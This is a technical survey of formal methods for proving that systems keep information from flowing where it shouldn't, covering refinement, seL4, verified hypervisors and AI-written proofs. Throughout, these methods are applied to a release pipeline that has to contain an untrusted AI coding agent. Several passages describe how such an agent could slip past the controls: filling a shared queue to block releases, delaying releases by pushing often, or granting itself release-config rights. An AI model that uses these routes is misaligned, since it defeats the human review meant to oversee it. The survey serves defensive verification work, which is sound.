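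### Simulation in both directions

A model may reveal some things on purpose, and it would be unreasonable to require more secrecy of the implementation than of the model. Alur and colleagues therefore compare what an observer can infer from each. After a run, the observer knows that a given property holds, knows that it fails, or does not know. Let *P* be the set of properties that matter. An implementation is a secrecy-preserving refinement of a model if, for every run *r* of the implementation, the model has a run *r′* such that

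1. *r* and *r′* look the same to the observer, and
2. whatever the observer can infer from *r* about a property in *P*, the observer could also infer from *r′* in the model.

For the four-trace example, *P* contains the single property "*u* is 1", and the observer sees the order of the rollouts. In the model, the observer can never infer *u*. The definition therefore accepts the three secure refinements and rejects the other six, each of which allows an order that reveals *u*.

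Checking the definition directly would mean reasoning about sets of runs. Alur and colleagues proved that two simpler checks are enough. Every visible trace of the implementation must be a trace of the model, as in ordinary refinement. The implementation must also simulate the model, meaning that each model state has a corresponding implementation state that agrees with it on the properties in *P* and can match its every step. Ordinary refinement proofs often use simulation too, but in the opposite direction, with the model simulating the implementation.

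The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an observer can infer a property from run *r* of the implementation but not from the matching run of the model. Then the model has another run that looks the same to the observer and lacks the property. The implementation can match that run step by step, so it also has a run that looks like *r* and lacks the property. This contradicts the assumption that the observer can infer the property from *r*.

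The main attraction of the two checks is that they can use existing refinement tools, but they are much stricter than the definition. An implementation that simulates the model can produce every visible trace the model can, so the engineer may not remove any visible behaviour. In the four-trace example, the checks certify only the model itself. They reject a fixed rollout order because it cannot produce the other order, although a fixed order is secure. Alur and colleagues point out that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and give a small example of a secure refinement that fails it. The method suits changes of internal representation, such as replacing a database, better than decisions about what the release step should do.

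Even changing how a program stores its data can leak information to an observer who counts internal steps. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battleship. One program stores the board as an array, and another stores a list of occupied cells for each row. Both give the same answers, so an opponent who sees only the answers learns the same from either program. But the list version takes four internal steps to answer "no" for an empty row and five for a row with a ship elsewhere in it, so an opponent who counts steps can also tell whether the row is empty.

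### Tracking what the observer cannot know

Morgan's Shadow semantics builds the observer's ignorance into the meaning of a program. Besides the visible variable *v* and the hidden variable *h*, it keeps a set *H*, the shadow of *h*, which contains every value *h* might have given what the observer has seen. Refinement may remove behaviours but may not shrink the shadow. That is, for each final result (*v*, *h*, *H*) of the implementation, the specification must have a result with the same *v* and *h* and a shadow that is a subset of *H*. An observer of the implementation therefore never knows more than an observer of the specification might have known.

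Morgan imagines the observer as an attacker with a debugger, who can pause between atomic commands, read the visible variables, see which line comes next, and remember everything. The attacker has these powers so that the ordinary refinement rules still hold. Suppose a visible variable *v* and a hidden variable *h* are each 0 or 1, and a program copies *h* into *v*, sets *v* to 0, and then sets *v* to either value by free choice. The last two commands are equivalent to the free choice alone, which an ordinary refinement can replace with "leave *v* alone". The resulting program reveals *h*. Since refinement must not introduce leaks, the original program must already count as revealing *h*, even though it overwrites the copy. The observer must therefore be able to remember past values.

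Refinement has to compare the three parts of a result together. Suppose one program chooses *h* from 0 and 1 and sets *v* to *h*, while another chooses *h* the same way but sets *v* to 1 − *h*. Taken separately, the possible values of *v*, the possible values of *h* and the possible shadows are the same for both programs. But if a later step adds *h* to *v*, the first program ends with 0 or 2 and the second always ends with 1. Morgan's definition distinguishes the two programs, so engineers can refine one step of a program without checking all the later steps again.

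For the four-trace example, let *u* be the hidden variable, with shadow {0, 1}, and let *v* record which service goes first. The engineer's release step shrinks the shadow to {0} or {1}, so it is not a refinement. "Always A" leaves the shadow at {0, 1}, so it passes. If the release step makes its choice in one atomic command, the method accepts exactly the three secure refinements. This is a better result than the determinism condition or the simulation checks achieve.

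The debugger makes the method stricter in other cases. A program that branches on *h* and does nothing in either branch still reveals *h*, because the attacker sees which branch it took. A release script that tests for waiting proposals and then does the same thing either way would therefore fail. This is right if the observer can read the job's log, but too strict if the observer is a running service that cannot. Morgan's theory also covers only sequential programs, not parallel jobs.

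Kammüller's *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* applies the idea to models closer to a pipeline. The framework, written in the proof assistant Isabelle and originally meant for analysing insider threats, describes an infrastructure as a graph of locations with actors and local policies. Each component of the state has an access label, and each actor has a clearance. Every component above the attacker's clearance gets a shadow, which at first contains all possible values. A step shrinks the shadow if it lets information about that component reach something the attacker can see. Kammüller proves on paper that noninterference holds exactly when no step shrinks a shadow. A general proof inside Isabelle was not feasible because it would have to range over components of different types.

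The example is a public flight map. Aircraft avoid certain secret locations, and a detour on the map would reveal them. A secure model therefore displays each aircraft's planned position instead of its real one. A refinement adds each aircraft's speed, calculated from the real positions. The refinement is correct in the ordinary sense, but a speed that does not fit the displayed route reveals the detour. A status page that shows how long each release took, calculated from the true length of a shared build queue, could leak information in the same way.

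By Kammüller's theorem, a refinement preserves the shadow condition if the abstraction function, restricted to the shadows, never maps two different values to the same one and maps the implementation's shadow onto the model's. The speed display doesn't meet these conditions because it shrinks the refined system's shadow while the model's stays the same. The theorem also excludes some harmless refinements. If engineers add a second confidential component, such as a flag for flights with sensitive passengers, the old model has no separate place to map it to, so the theorem does not apply even if nothing leaks. It is mainly useful for adding visible components that don't depend on confidential ones.

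### Splitting a component

The release step is one part in the model, but a real one may consist of an image fetcher, a signature checker and an installer. Van der Meyden studied this kind of refinement, in which a designer divides the parts of an architecture into smaller ones. He proved that any system that complies with the detailed architecture also complies with the original if every original part has at least one successor and a flow between two new parts is allowed only if the policy allowed it between the parts they came from. The proof covers Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, Haigh and Young's, and three stricter ones, all for deterministic machines.

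A shared build cache shows why the rule is useful. Suppose the agent's test jobs write to the cache and the release step reads from it. The designer has to assign the cache to one of the four original parts. It cannot belong to the agent, because the release step reads from it and the agent may not influence the release step. It cannot belong to the release step or the store, because the agent writes to it and may not influence either of them. That leaves the reviewer, but assigning the cache to the reviewer means claiming that somebody reviews what goes into it. The architecture is then formally correct, and the assumption it depends on is explicit.

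### Steps that parallel components can see

Another problem arises when a component has several parts, because they run concurrently. A model usually treats a release as one atomic step, while the implementation takes many. Refinement compares the states before and after the release and leaves out the intermediate states, which other jobs can still observe.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with threads that exchange messages on a multicore machine. The example policy allows thread 1 to send to thread 2, thread 2 to thread 3 and thread 3 to thread 1. Like the review gate, it lets information from thread 1 reach thread 3 only through an intermediary. In the model, sending is a single atomic step that adds the message to the recipient's queue if the policy permits it and the queue has room. A plausible implementation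 leaks information in two places.

- It adds one to a counter of attempted messages before it checks the policy, and subtracts one again if the policy forbids the message. The completed call leaves no trace. But the recipient, running on another core, can read the counter in the meantime and learn that somebody tried to send.
- It returns an error if the recipient's queue is full. The recipient controls how full the queue is by reading messages or leaving them there, so it can signal to the sender, although the policy allows information to flow only from sender to recipient.

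An ordinary refinement proof that compares only queue contents succeeds for this implementation. Methods for sequential systems detect the error message but miss the counter.

Both leaks have counterparts in pipelines. A release job might mark a service as "updating" in a shared registry, then remove the mark when a check shows that the change lacks approval. If a load balancer reads the registry before the mark is removed, it diverts traffic because of a change that nobody approved. If test jobs and release jobs share a queue of limited length, an agent can fill the queue and make the release job report that no slot is free.

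An earlier method, transparent trace refinement, was developed while verifying a hypervisor. It requires that whenever an implementation step changes what some part of the system can observe, the matching model step changes it too. This is enough if the policy forbids all flows between parts, because a secure model then has no steps in which one part changes what another can observe. It fails if the policy allows some flows, as Sun and colleagues show with a faulty permission check that lets thread 1 write directly to thread 3's queue. The method accepts this write because the model contains a step with the same effect, performed by thread 2. In a pipeline, the agent's job could write to production, and the proof would match this with a legitimate write by the release step.

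Sun and colleagues prevent such matches with a step mapping, a function that declares each implementation step either silent or the counterpart of one particular step in the model. The proof then has to show four things:

1. The initial states of implementation and model correspond.
2. After a silent step, the implementation still corresponds to the same state of the model.
3. After any other step, it corresponds to the state that the designated model step produces, and the same part performs both steps.
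4. Two implementation states look the same to a part exactly when the corresponding model states do.

Silent steps, which have no counterpart in the model, therefore cannot change what anyone sees. Adding one to the counter has to be a silent step, but it fails because the recipient can see it. The queue-full error fails the fourth requirement because nothing in the model corresponds to it. In programs that use locks, the mapping is usually easy to find. While a thread holds the lock on a queue, no other thread can read the queue, so all the steps before the lock is released are silent, and the release is the counterpart of the atomic send. Sun and colleagues proved that both unwinding conditions carry over from the model to the implementation, including for intransitive policies.

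They applied the method to ARINC 653, an avionics standard for operating systems that keep applications in separate partitions. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, had already found six covert channels in the single-core version of the standard and in three products that implement it. Their refinement method also related the events of the two levels. It could treat each kernel call as atomic because single-core kernels usually disable interrupts while they work, but that assumption fails on several cores.

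Sun and colleagues found that two known channels also exist in the multicore standard. One is the queue-full error. The other arises because the send and receive functions do not check that a port belongs to the partition using it, so a program can manipulate other partitions' ports by guessing their identifiers. The repaired version checks ownership and silently discards messages when a queue is full. They proved this version secure, but applications now have to cope with lost messages. Such losses would hardly be acceptable for a release job, so separate queues for test and release jobs would be the better repair.

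The extra work was small. For the communication part of ARINC 653, the proof input was 953 lines, of which 48 were specific to security, and the verification took four weeks. A second case study, a sealed-bid auction in which bidders receive information about the bids only through a publisher, took three weeks.

One of the method's two restrictions that matter for pipelines is that the model may not contain visible choices. This excludes the four-trace model until its author chooses a fixed rollout order. Sun and colleagues argue that the restriction causes little trouble in practice and cite several verified kernels. Kernels are a favourable case, though, since their designers settle most visible behaviour in advance.

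The proof also does not cover timing. Sun and colleagues assume that which thread runs next does not depend on secret or observable data, and they do not count an operation's duration as something a thread can see. In many pipelines, pushes compete with releases for build machines, so an agent can delay a release by pushing often, and a proof by this method would not rule that out.

### Changes to a TLA+ specification

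An ordinary TLA+ specification defines which steps are possible, but not who takes them or who sees the result. Every method in this section needs at least some of that information. For the four-part pipeline, what the release step and the store can observe might be written as follows.

```
View(d) == CASE d = "release" -> <<approved, live>>
             [] d = "store"   -> live
```

This already exposes the flawed `Release2` step, which installs the newest or the oldest approved change depending on whether proposals are waiting. Two states with the same `approved` and `live` but different `proposed` look the same to the release step and the store, but the step can install a different change in each. TLC can search for such pairs by starting two copies of the model in every pair of states that look alike and taking one step. Some of these states may be unreachable, so a few alarms may be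 false.

To meet the determinism condition, the modeller replaces `\E c \in approved` in `Release` with a rule such as `Max(approved)` and adds a rule for when the step happens. The `\E` in `Propose` can stay if the modeller treats each possible proposal as a separate action, since the agent is free to choose what to propose. Treating the release step's choice the same way would be a mistake, because the unwinding conditions compare the same action in two states and would no longer cover how the release step chooses between installing change 1 and change 2.

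Mantel's operators translate into a rule about guards, the conditions under which a step may happen. Suppose an engineer wants to allow `Release` only if a condition `G(proposed)` holds. After the last approval, states that differ only in `proposed` are equivalent for production. The stronger operator allows `Release` only if the condition holds in all equivalent states, and the cautious one allows it if the condition holds in at least one.

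```
Strong   == Release /\ \A p \in SUBSET Changes :
                         approved \subseteq p => G(p)
Cautious == Release /\ \E p \in SUBSET Changes :
                         approved \subseteq p /\ G(p)
```

If `G` requires that no proposal is waiting, `Strong` blocks every release until all possible changes have approval, and `Cautious` has no effect. A modeller who sees this will probably drop the condition.

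The simulation checks require a second refinement check with the roles of model and implementation exchanged. The usual check uses the abstraction function, while the reverse check needs expressions that compute the implementation's variables, including caches and retry counters, from the model's variables. These expressions must leave unreviewed content and everything visible unchanged. TLA+ ignores steps that change nothing, so the result holds only for observers who cannot count internal steps.

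For the Shadow, the modeller adds a variable that holds the values *u* could still have. In the four-trace example, `Orders(w)` is the set of services that may go first when *u* is `w`.

```
First == \E s \in Orders(u) :
           /\ first' = s
           /\ possible' = {w \in possible : s \in Orders(w)}
           /\ UNCHANGED u
```

If `possible` starts as `{0, 1}`, the invariant `possible = {0, 1}` holds for the three secure refinements and fails for the other six. An invariant is enough because the line that updates `possible` repeats the description of how the release step chooses. The release step and the update should use the same definition of `Orders`, since changing only one of them would make the check meaningless.

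Sun and colleagues' method requires the most detailed specification, with a separate action for every step that a parallel job could observe. An ordinary refinement check accepts any step of the original pipeline model, `Abs`, as a match, but the step mapping must specify which one matches each action. TLC can check these matches as a property of steps.

```
StepMap == [][ /\ (Lock \/ Fetch \/ Write) => UNCHANGED Abs!vars
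               /\ Unlock => Abs!Release ]_vars
```

The modeller also has to record who performs each action and list everything other jobs can read, including error codes and temporary marks.

Some of this work can be automated. *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products* (Yavuz, 2026) presents a script that takes an algorithm in PlusCal, a programming-style notation for TLA+, and generates the two-copy version. Engineers can check the result with TLC or prove it with the TLA+ proof system. The script is designed for differential privacy rather than noninterference. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a program's outputs. Yavuz leaves concurrent systems to future work. Both copies must take the same branch at every test, and a run gets stuck if they cannot. A pipeline team that adapted the script would have to treat a stuck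 run as a possible leak, because an invariant that covers only finished runs would miss it.

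## Proofs that reach running code, and their assumptions

The methods in the previous section connect one specification to another. For a few small components, researchers have extended the connection to the code that runs. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and offers only basic services such as memory, threads and messages. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues report a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce a form of intransitive noninterference.

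Earlier information-flow proofs for kernels applied to models of the code. For INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time system, engineers proved the property of a detailed handwritten model, and only a careful informal argument linked that model to the code. An implementation error could invalidate such a result, and the model can become outdated when the code changes. For seL4, a computer can recheck the whole argument after every change to the C code.

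### From access rights to information flow

A program on seL4 can use a kernel object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that names the object and a set of access rights. At startup, one thread has complete authority. It divides the system into partitions, gives each partition its capabilities, and destroys itself. The theorem applies from then on and assumes that all remaining user programs are malicious and work together.

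The proof builds on two earlier ones. In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the C code refines an abstract specification. That proof took about 25 person-years. In 2011, Sewell and colleagues proved two properties of the specification, integrity and authority confinement, in about 10 person-months. Murray and colleagues then proved noninterference for the specification, which by then had 4,970 lines, and used the 2009 proof to extend the result to the C code. They estimate that working on the specification instead of the code reduced the effort about tenfold.

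Authority confinement is the property a pipeline would need most. It is defined relative to an access control policy, a graph that records which rights each subject has over each other subject. An abstraction function assigns every kernel object and memory location to a subject. If the graph covers all the authority in the current state, and no subject may hand capabilities to another, then the graph also covers all the authority in every state the kernel can reach. Integrity means that a running thread can change only what the policy permits. Without authority confinement, a thread could stay within its rights in one step and acquire new rights for the next. For example, a coding agent that may not edit the release configuration could gain that right if it is allowed to add itself to the group of people who can.

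Murray and colleagues compute the information-flow policy from the same graph. They list everything each partition can learn about, including data that the kernel reads and reveals in the result of a call. One partition may influence another if the first has rights that let it change anything on the second's list. In their example, partition 1 may send notifications to partition 2, and partition 2 may read a page of partition 1's memory, so the policy allows information to flow from 1 to 2 but not back.

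The deletion test from 1982 does not suit seL4. The scheduler gives partitions fixed time slices in a fixed order, so it always knows how often each one has run, and no definition could sensibly require this to stay hidden. Murray and colleagues use a property called nonleakage, which varies the contents of partitions instead of deleting their actions. For a partition *p* and a number of steps *n*, let *sources* be the set of partitions that may pass information to *p* during those steps, directly or through others. Nonleakage holds if, for all *p*, *n* and reachable states *s* and *t*,

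If *s* and *t* agree on the scheduler's state and on everything the partitions in *sources* can observe, then *p* observes the same after *n* steps from *s* as after *n* steps from *t*.

The set *sources* comes from a backward pass like the one in Haigh and Young's definition. Suppose the reviewer, the agent and the release step of the four-part pipeline were partitions that each ran once, in that order. Then the agent would not be among the sources for the production store, so its private data could not affect what the store holds.

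A real pipeline reacts to pushes instead of following a fixed schedule, and production should not depend on whether somebody has pushed. Nonleakage does not hide how often a partition has acted, so a pipeline proof would need a property that does hide it.

Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage using the unwinding conditions described earlier. Sewell's integrity theorem already supplied the integrity condition, so most of the new work went into the confidentiality condition, especially for calls that let partitions communicate. When a partition sends a one-way notification, the kernel reads the state of the channel and of any thread waiting there. Murray and colleagues had to show that the sender sees the same result for every possible state of the channel. The queue-full error in the ARINC 653 standard would have violated this requirement, because it tells the sender that the channel is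 full.

### Open choices as signs of hidden storage

Nonleakage still holds after refinement because it allows no open choice whose result a user program can see. This strictness also helped Murray and colleagues find covert storage channels, which pass information through stored data not intended for communication.

The abstract specification omits much of the memory that the C kernel keeps for its own use. In some places, what the C code returns to a program depends on data in this memory that another partition may have influenced. The specification lacks this data, so it permits several results without showing what determines the choice. The proof fails at each of these places because two states that look the same to the program can lead to different results.

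Murray and colleagues added the missing data to the specification and stated how the kernel makes the choice. They then had to prove functional correctness and integrity again for the extended specification. This work took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The noninterference proofs took about 26 and a new scheduler about 2. The specification still leaves open some choices that the kernel never reveals to programs, such as how it assigns hardware identifiers to address spaces.

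Other channels were already present in the specification. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program that gives up its own capability may be able to tell whether another partition still holds one. Nobody had explicitly considered this channel before the proof. The kernel also does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Murray and colleagues left both features in the kernel but excluded them through conditions on the initial configuration, and proved that these conditions are sufficient. Apart from the scheduler and one minor simplification, they did not change the C code.

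This way of finding channels works only for data that the kernel reads. If engineers port seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forget to clear them when switching partitions, one partition can leave a message there for the next. The proof may still succeed because neither the specification nor the kernel code mentions the registers. A build machine that keeps an undocumented directory between jobs would cause the same problem in a pipeline proof.

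### What the seL4 proof assumes

Murray and colleagues give three reasons why published security proofs have failed in the past: the proof was invalid, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property meant less than people thought. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL makes an invalid proof very unlikely, since every deduction has to pass through a small checking core. The assumptions are more likely to be the problem. The table combines the assumptions in the original paper with the current list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

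| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Consequence or current status |
|---|---|---|
| The initial configuration matches the policy | The initial thread can hand out any right | Engineers must check the setup or verify the program that performs it |
| Only the timer interrupt is enabled | The kernel does not isolate other interrupts | Device drivers have to poll their devices |
| A spare copy exists of every capability that crosses a partition boundary | Deleting the last capability can reveal information | Channels between partitions are permanent |
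| No device misuses direct memory access (DMA) | A device could overwrite the kernel | Drivers for such devices need their own proof |
| Boot code and assembly are correct | The C proof does not cover them | Engineers review about 1,200 lines of boot code and 340 lines of Arm assembly by hand |
| Compiler and linker are correct | The main proof is about C, not machine code | On some architectures, a tool verifies the compiled binary, which removes this assumption |
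| The hardware, including its caches, behaves as modelled | The proof reaches only as far as the hardware model | Still assumed |

The original theorem also covers only single-processor machines. Murray and colleagues merge everything a partition does between two timer ticks into one step, which is valid because no other partition can observe the system until the next switch. This simplification cannot be used for a pipeline, where jobs run at the same time on many machines.

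The theorem does not cover timing. A partition can delay the next one by making a system call just before its own time slice ends. Partitions that share a cache can learn about one another by timing their own memory accesses. Flushing the caches at every switch would help, but it slows the system, and some processors lack the necessary instructions. Sison (2026) recounts an evaluation of x86 and Arm processors that had no instructions for clearing many of the data stores inside a core. Some of the features concerned could not be switched off either, which left some timing channels impossible to close. Researchers are now extending the existing seL4 proofs with requirements for preventing timing leaks.

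The kernel that Murray and colleagues verified runs on 32-bit Arm processors. The verification company Proofcraft has since completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, after proving functional correctness and integrity. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the result depends on the same published assumptions. A proof for one architecture does not automatically hold for another, and the seL4 project warns that some properties are unavailable on some platforms and configurations. Operators therefore have to check which theorems apply to their exact build.

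### Hypervisors in the cloud

A hypervisor lets several virtual machines share one computer. In a public cloud, these may belong to customers who have no reason to trust each other. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, comes with more than two million lines of code, far too many for a proof like seL4's. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues avoided verifying most of this code by moving the parts that protect virtual machines' data into a core of 3,800 lines and treating the rest as untrusted. Since the core mediates all access to virtual machines, a theorem about the core holds regardless of what the rest of the hypervisor does. Verifying the resulting system, SeKVM, took two person-years.

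The SeKVM project produced transparent trace refinement, which Sun and colleagues later found insufficient when a policy allows some flows. SeKVM also gives direct evidence that refinement alone is not enough, because the implementation could match an insecure specification. Li and colleagues found bugs in its core, most of them during the noninterference proofs.

Strict noninterference would also forbid legitimate behaviour, such as a virtual machine sending encrypted data through an untrusted network driver. In the SeKVM proof, a "data oracle" supplies a stand-in for each value that a machine releases on purpose. The stand-in does not depend on other machines' private data, so any influence those data still have must be unintentional. The theorem does not cover side channels, and it assumes that the compiler and machine model are correct.

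Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a similar design into commercial use. In December 2025, it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust component that runs beneath its main hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must go through the engine for every operation that touches their data. Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) reports about 260,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL models and proofs. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* reports that the total had reached 330,000 lines by the time AWS made the engine generally available with its Graviton5 processors.

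The engineers first proved that each verified function meets a contract: from any state that satisfies the function's precondition, it terminates in a state that satisfies the postcondition. A more abstract specification describes each hypercall, a request to the engine, as a single atomic step, and a refinement argument connects the two levels. The main security theorems are:

- **Confidentiality:** if two states look the same to an observer, they still look the same after a step, except for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release.
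- **Integrity:** an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.

Ordinary refinement preserves the integrity theorem, which Mulligan describes as a safety property, but does not generally preserve noninterference properties like the confidentiality theorem.

The permitted releases are flows of declassified information out of a virtual machine. Some release is unavoidable, because serving a request reveals to the hypervisor that the machine made it. The confidentiality theorem's value to a customer therefore depends on which flows the specification permits and what it allows the observer to see.

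The proofs do not yet cover the entire engine. *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the abort handling had been verified. The code that manages PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller remained to be verified. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. They also rely on AWS's own formal definition of μRust, the subset of Rust used to write the engine. AWS's engineers verified the locks and other concurrency primitives with separate tools, so the full argument spans several proof systems. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

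### AI-written proofs

Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts years. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to the work because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so a model can make mistakes and try again without anyone having to trust the model.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system not designed for verification. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days, including building the verification framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, or 240 for every line of the kernel. The two researchers still planned the overall proof and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their prompts are about three times as long as their paper.

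The xv6 theorem covers lower-level details than the main seL4 proof. It applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so it covers boot code, assembly, direct memory access and several processors at once, and it does not rely on the compiler. The proof work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. The developers had missed one because they tested only on the QEMU emulator, whose default settings differ from the RISC-V specification. QEMU automatically records which memory pages a program has used, while a processor that follows the specification does so only if the boot code enables this, and xv6's did not. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a bug in the official RISC-V model. Their theorem does not include noninterference, so it does not rule out that one process can leak data to another.

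Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a broader project in which Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq then checked. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or roughly 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points. Claude also found bugs that had escaped testing for years. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, takes an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

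According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each entry point rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions on inputs under 64 megabytes. The programs are single-threaded, statically linked and compiled for RISC-V, and they run in a model of Linux. Servers with Intel or Arm processors run different machine code, compiled from the same source. A library that returned wrong results without crashing could still satisfy the theorem, and an application that calls the library differently from the fuzz test may reach code the proof does not cover. Freedom from crashes is a trace property, so these proofs do not address whether unreviewed content can influence production.

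As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first write specifications of how an application should behave. For xv6, the statement of the main theorem about shell sessions depends on 630 definitions totalling 4,627 lines, plus the processor model and other external material. That is far less to read than 1.6 million lines of proof, but Rocq cannot check whether the definitions express what users need.

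Errors can also occur where verified code meets unverified code. The blogger kirancodes ran a fuzzer on a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, has a similar boundary within a single project. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team proved the protocol sound in Lean and also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. A faster C++ verifier, intended for daily use, agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the published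 paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

### Why a pipeline is harder to verify

Reducing the effort of proof does not by itself make a whole pipeline verifiable. A refinement proof needs the system's code, and a pipeline has no single codebase. One company may host the repository, another may run the builds, and a third may operate the registry and the production machines. If a service is closed, the team can only specify its documented interface and assume that the service follows the specification. This resembles seL4's assumption about hardware, but a hosted service can change at any time without the team's involvement.

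Having several owners also limits what a team can do when a proof fails. Murray and colleagues could extend the specification, replace the scheduler or rule out a feature in every supported configuration. A pipeline team that discovers a leak through its build service's cache can stop using the cache or ask the supplier to change it. The team cannot make that change itself or rerun the proof on the supplier's next version.

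A supplier's proof helps only with the property it covers. The Nitro Isolation Engine's theorems support the assumption that another customer's virtual machine cannot read or alter a build machine's memory. They do not cover which files the build machine downloads or who has permission to start it.

Authority confinement also depends on conditions that pipelines rarely meet. On seL4, the initial thread destroys itself, and partitions cannot pass capabilities to one another. A pipeline's administrators keep their authority and use it to add repositories, roles and service accounts, so the deployed system can drift from the configuration the team verified.

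SeKVM suggests a smaller goal, since its verified core is less than 0.2 percent of the code that comes with KVM. A pipeline team could allow only one small service to write to production and prove that this service installs exactly the content a reviewer approved. If AI agents write the proofs, the effort might well be acceptable. But the result would extend to the pipeline only if nothing else can write to production. SeKVM's core can rely on the processor to enforce this kind of restriction because it runs at a higher privilege level than the rest of the hypervisor. In a cloud account, the restriction depends on the provider's permission system, whose code the team cannot verify, and on settings that the team's own administrators can change.

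## Formal models of deployment pipelines and what they omit

A team rarely has all the code of its pipeline, so published models cover either single stages or the overall design. The most instructive one describes a merge queue, a service that tests proposed changes (pull requests) and merges them into the main branch in order. Danjou's *How We Formally Verified Our Merge Queue with TLA+* describes how the company Mergify modelled its own queue after reworking the code. The engineers did not trust the new code even though it had passed hundreds of tests. Danjou, who had never used TLA+, had Claude draft a specification from the Python code and then spent about a week correcting it.

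### Mergify's merge queue

Mergify treats the queue as a train of cars, each holding one or more pull requests. Six variables describe its state:

- `train` is the order of the cars.
- `cars` records which pull requests are in each car and what state the car is in.
- `waiting`, `merged` and `ejected` are sets of pull requests that are not in a car.
- `freezeAffected` is the set of pull requests that a freeze rule currently blocks, for instance during a deployment freeze.

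A car normally goes from `preparing` to `waiting_for_ci`, while automated tests run, and then to `waiting_for_merge`. Danjou lists four invariants that mattered most:

- `NoPRLost`: every pull request is waiting, in a car, merged or ejected.
- `NoDuplicatePR`: no pull request is in two of these places at once.
- `NoFrozenPRMerging`: no car in `waiting_for_merge` contains a frozen pull request.
- `ScopeConsistency`: all pull requests in a car have the same scope, such as frontend or backend.

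TLC checked the model with 8 pull requests, 2 scopes and 3 parallel checks. It explored 468,000 distinct states in under a minute and found two bugs. Both had been in production for years, but events had never happened in the order that triggers them.

The first bug lets the queue merge a frozen change:

1. A car containing pull request 3 passes its tests and enters `waiting_for_merge`.
2. A freeze rule takes effect. Pull request 3 joins `freezeAffected`, but the car's state stays the same.
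3. A separate action should now move the car to `frozen`. Before it does, the merge action runs, finds the car in `waiting_for_merge`, and merges it.

The Python code had the same gap. Mergify closed it by re-evaluating a car as soon as a freeze affects anything in it, and added a condition to the model's merge action. That condition alone would not satisfy `NoFrozenPRMerging`, which, read literally, already fails after step 2, before anything merges. To satisfy it, the car also has to become `frozen` in the same step as the freeze.

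TLC could find this race only because the model splits the freeze into two steps. If Danjou had modeled the freeze as one step, the race could not have occurred in the model, and the bug would have stayed in the code.

The second bug comes from an optimisation. The tests for each car include the changes from all the cars ahead of it, so one good result can stand for several:

1. Cars A, B and C are in the queue, and B is still in `preparing`.
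2. The tests for C pass. They covered A, B and C together, so the queue doesn't wait for separate results for A and B.
3. The queue promotes both to `waiting_for_merge`, although B has no merge branch and no test data yet.
4. The merge code runs on B, takes the wrong path, and drops signals because the fields they depend on are empty.

The queue now promotes only cars that have reached `waiting_for_ci` or a later state. Danjou concedes that a simple unit test could have caught the bug, but nobody had thought to write one.

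Two other invariants, `OrderingRespected` and `SubBatchMergeOrdering`, turned out to check nothing. They referred to cars in the state "merged", but the model deletes a car when it merges, so no car is ever in that state. The invariants therefore hold trivially, and TLC gives no warning. Danjou's remedy is to break the property on purpose and confirm that TLC reports the violation. Aviator's *Modeling a merge queue with TLA+* includes such a test, in which the engineer changed the expected final state to a wrong one and got a counterexample.

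Danjou found it harder to decide what to leave out than to learn the syntax. The model omits:

- the timer that delays batching, because it does not affect the order of merges
- the re-checking of merge conditions, which Danjou considers separate from the queue's safety
- the GitHub interface and git operations, which are input and output rather than state logic
- parallel queues, which the model replaces with a single queue and the rule about scopes

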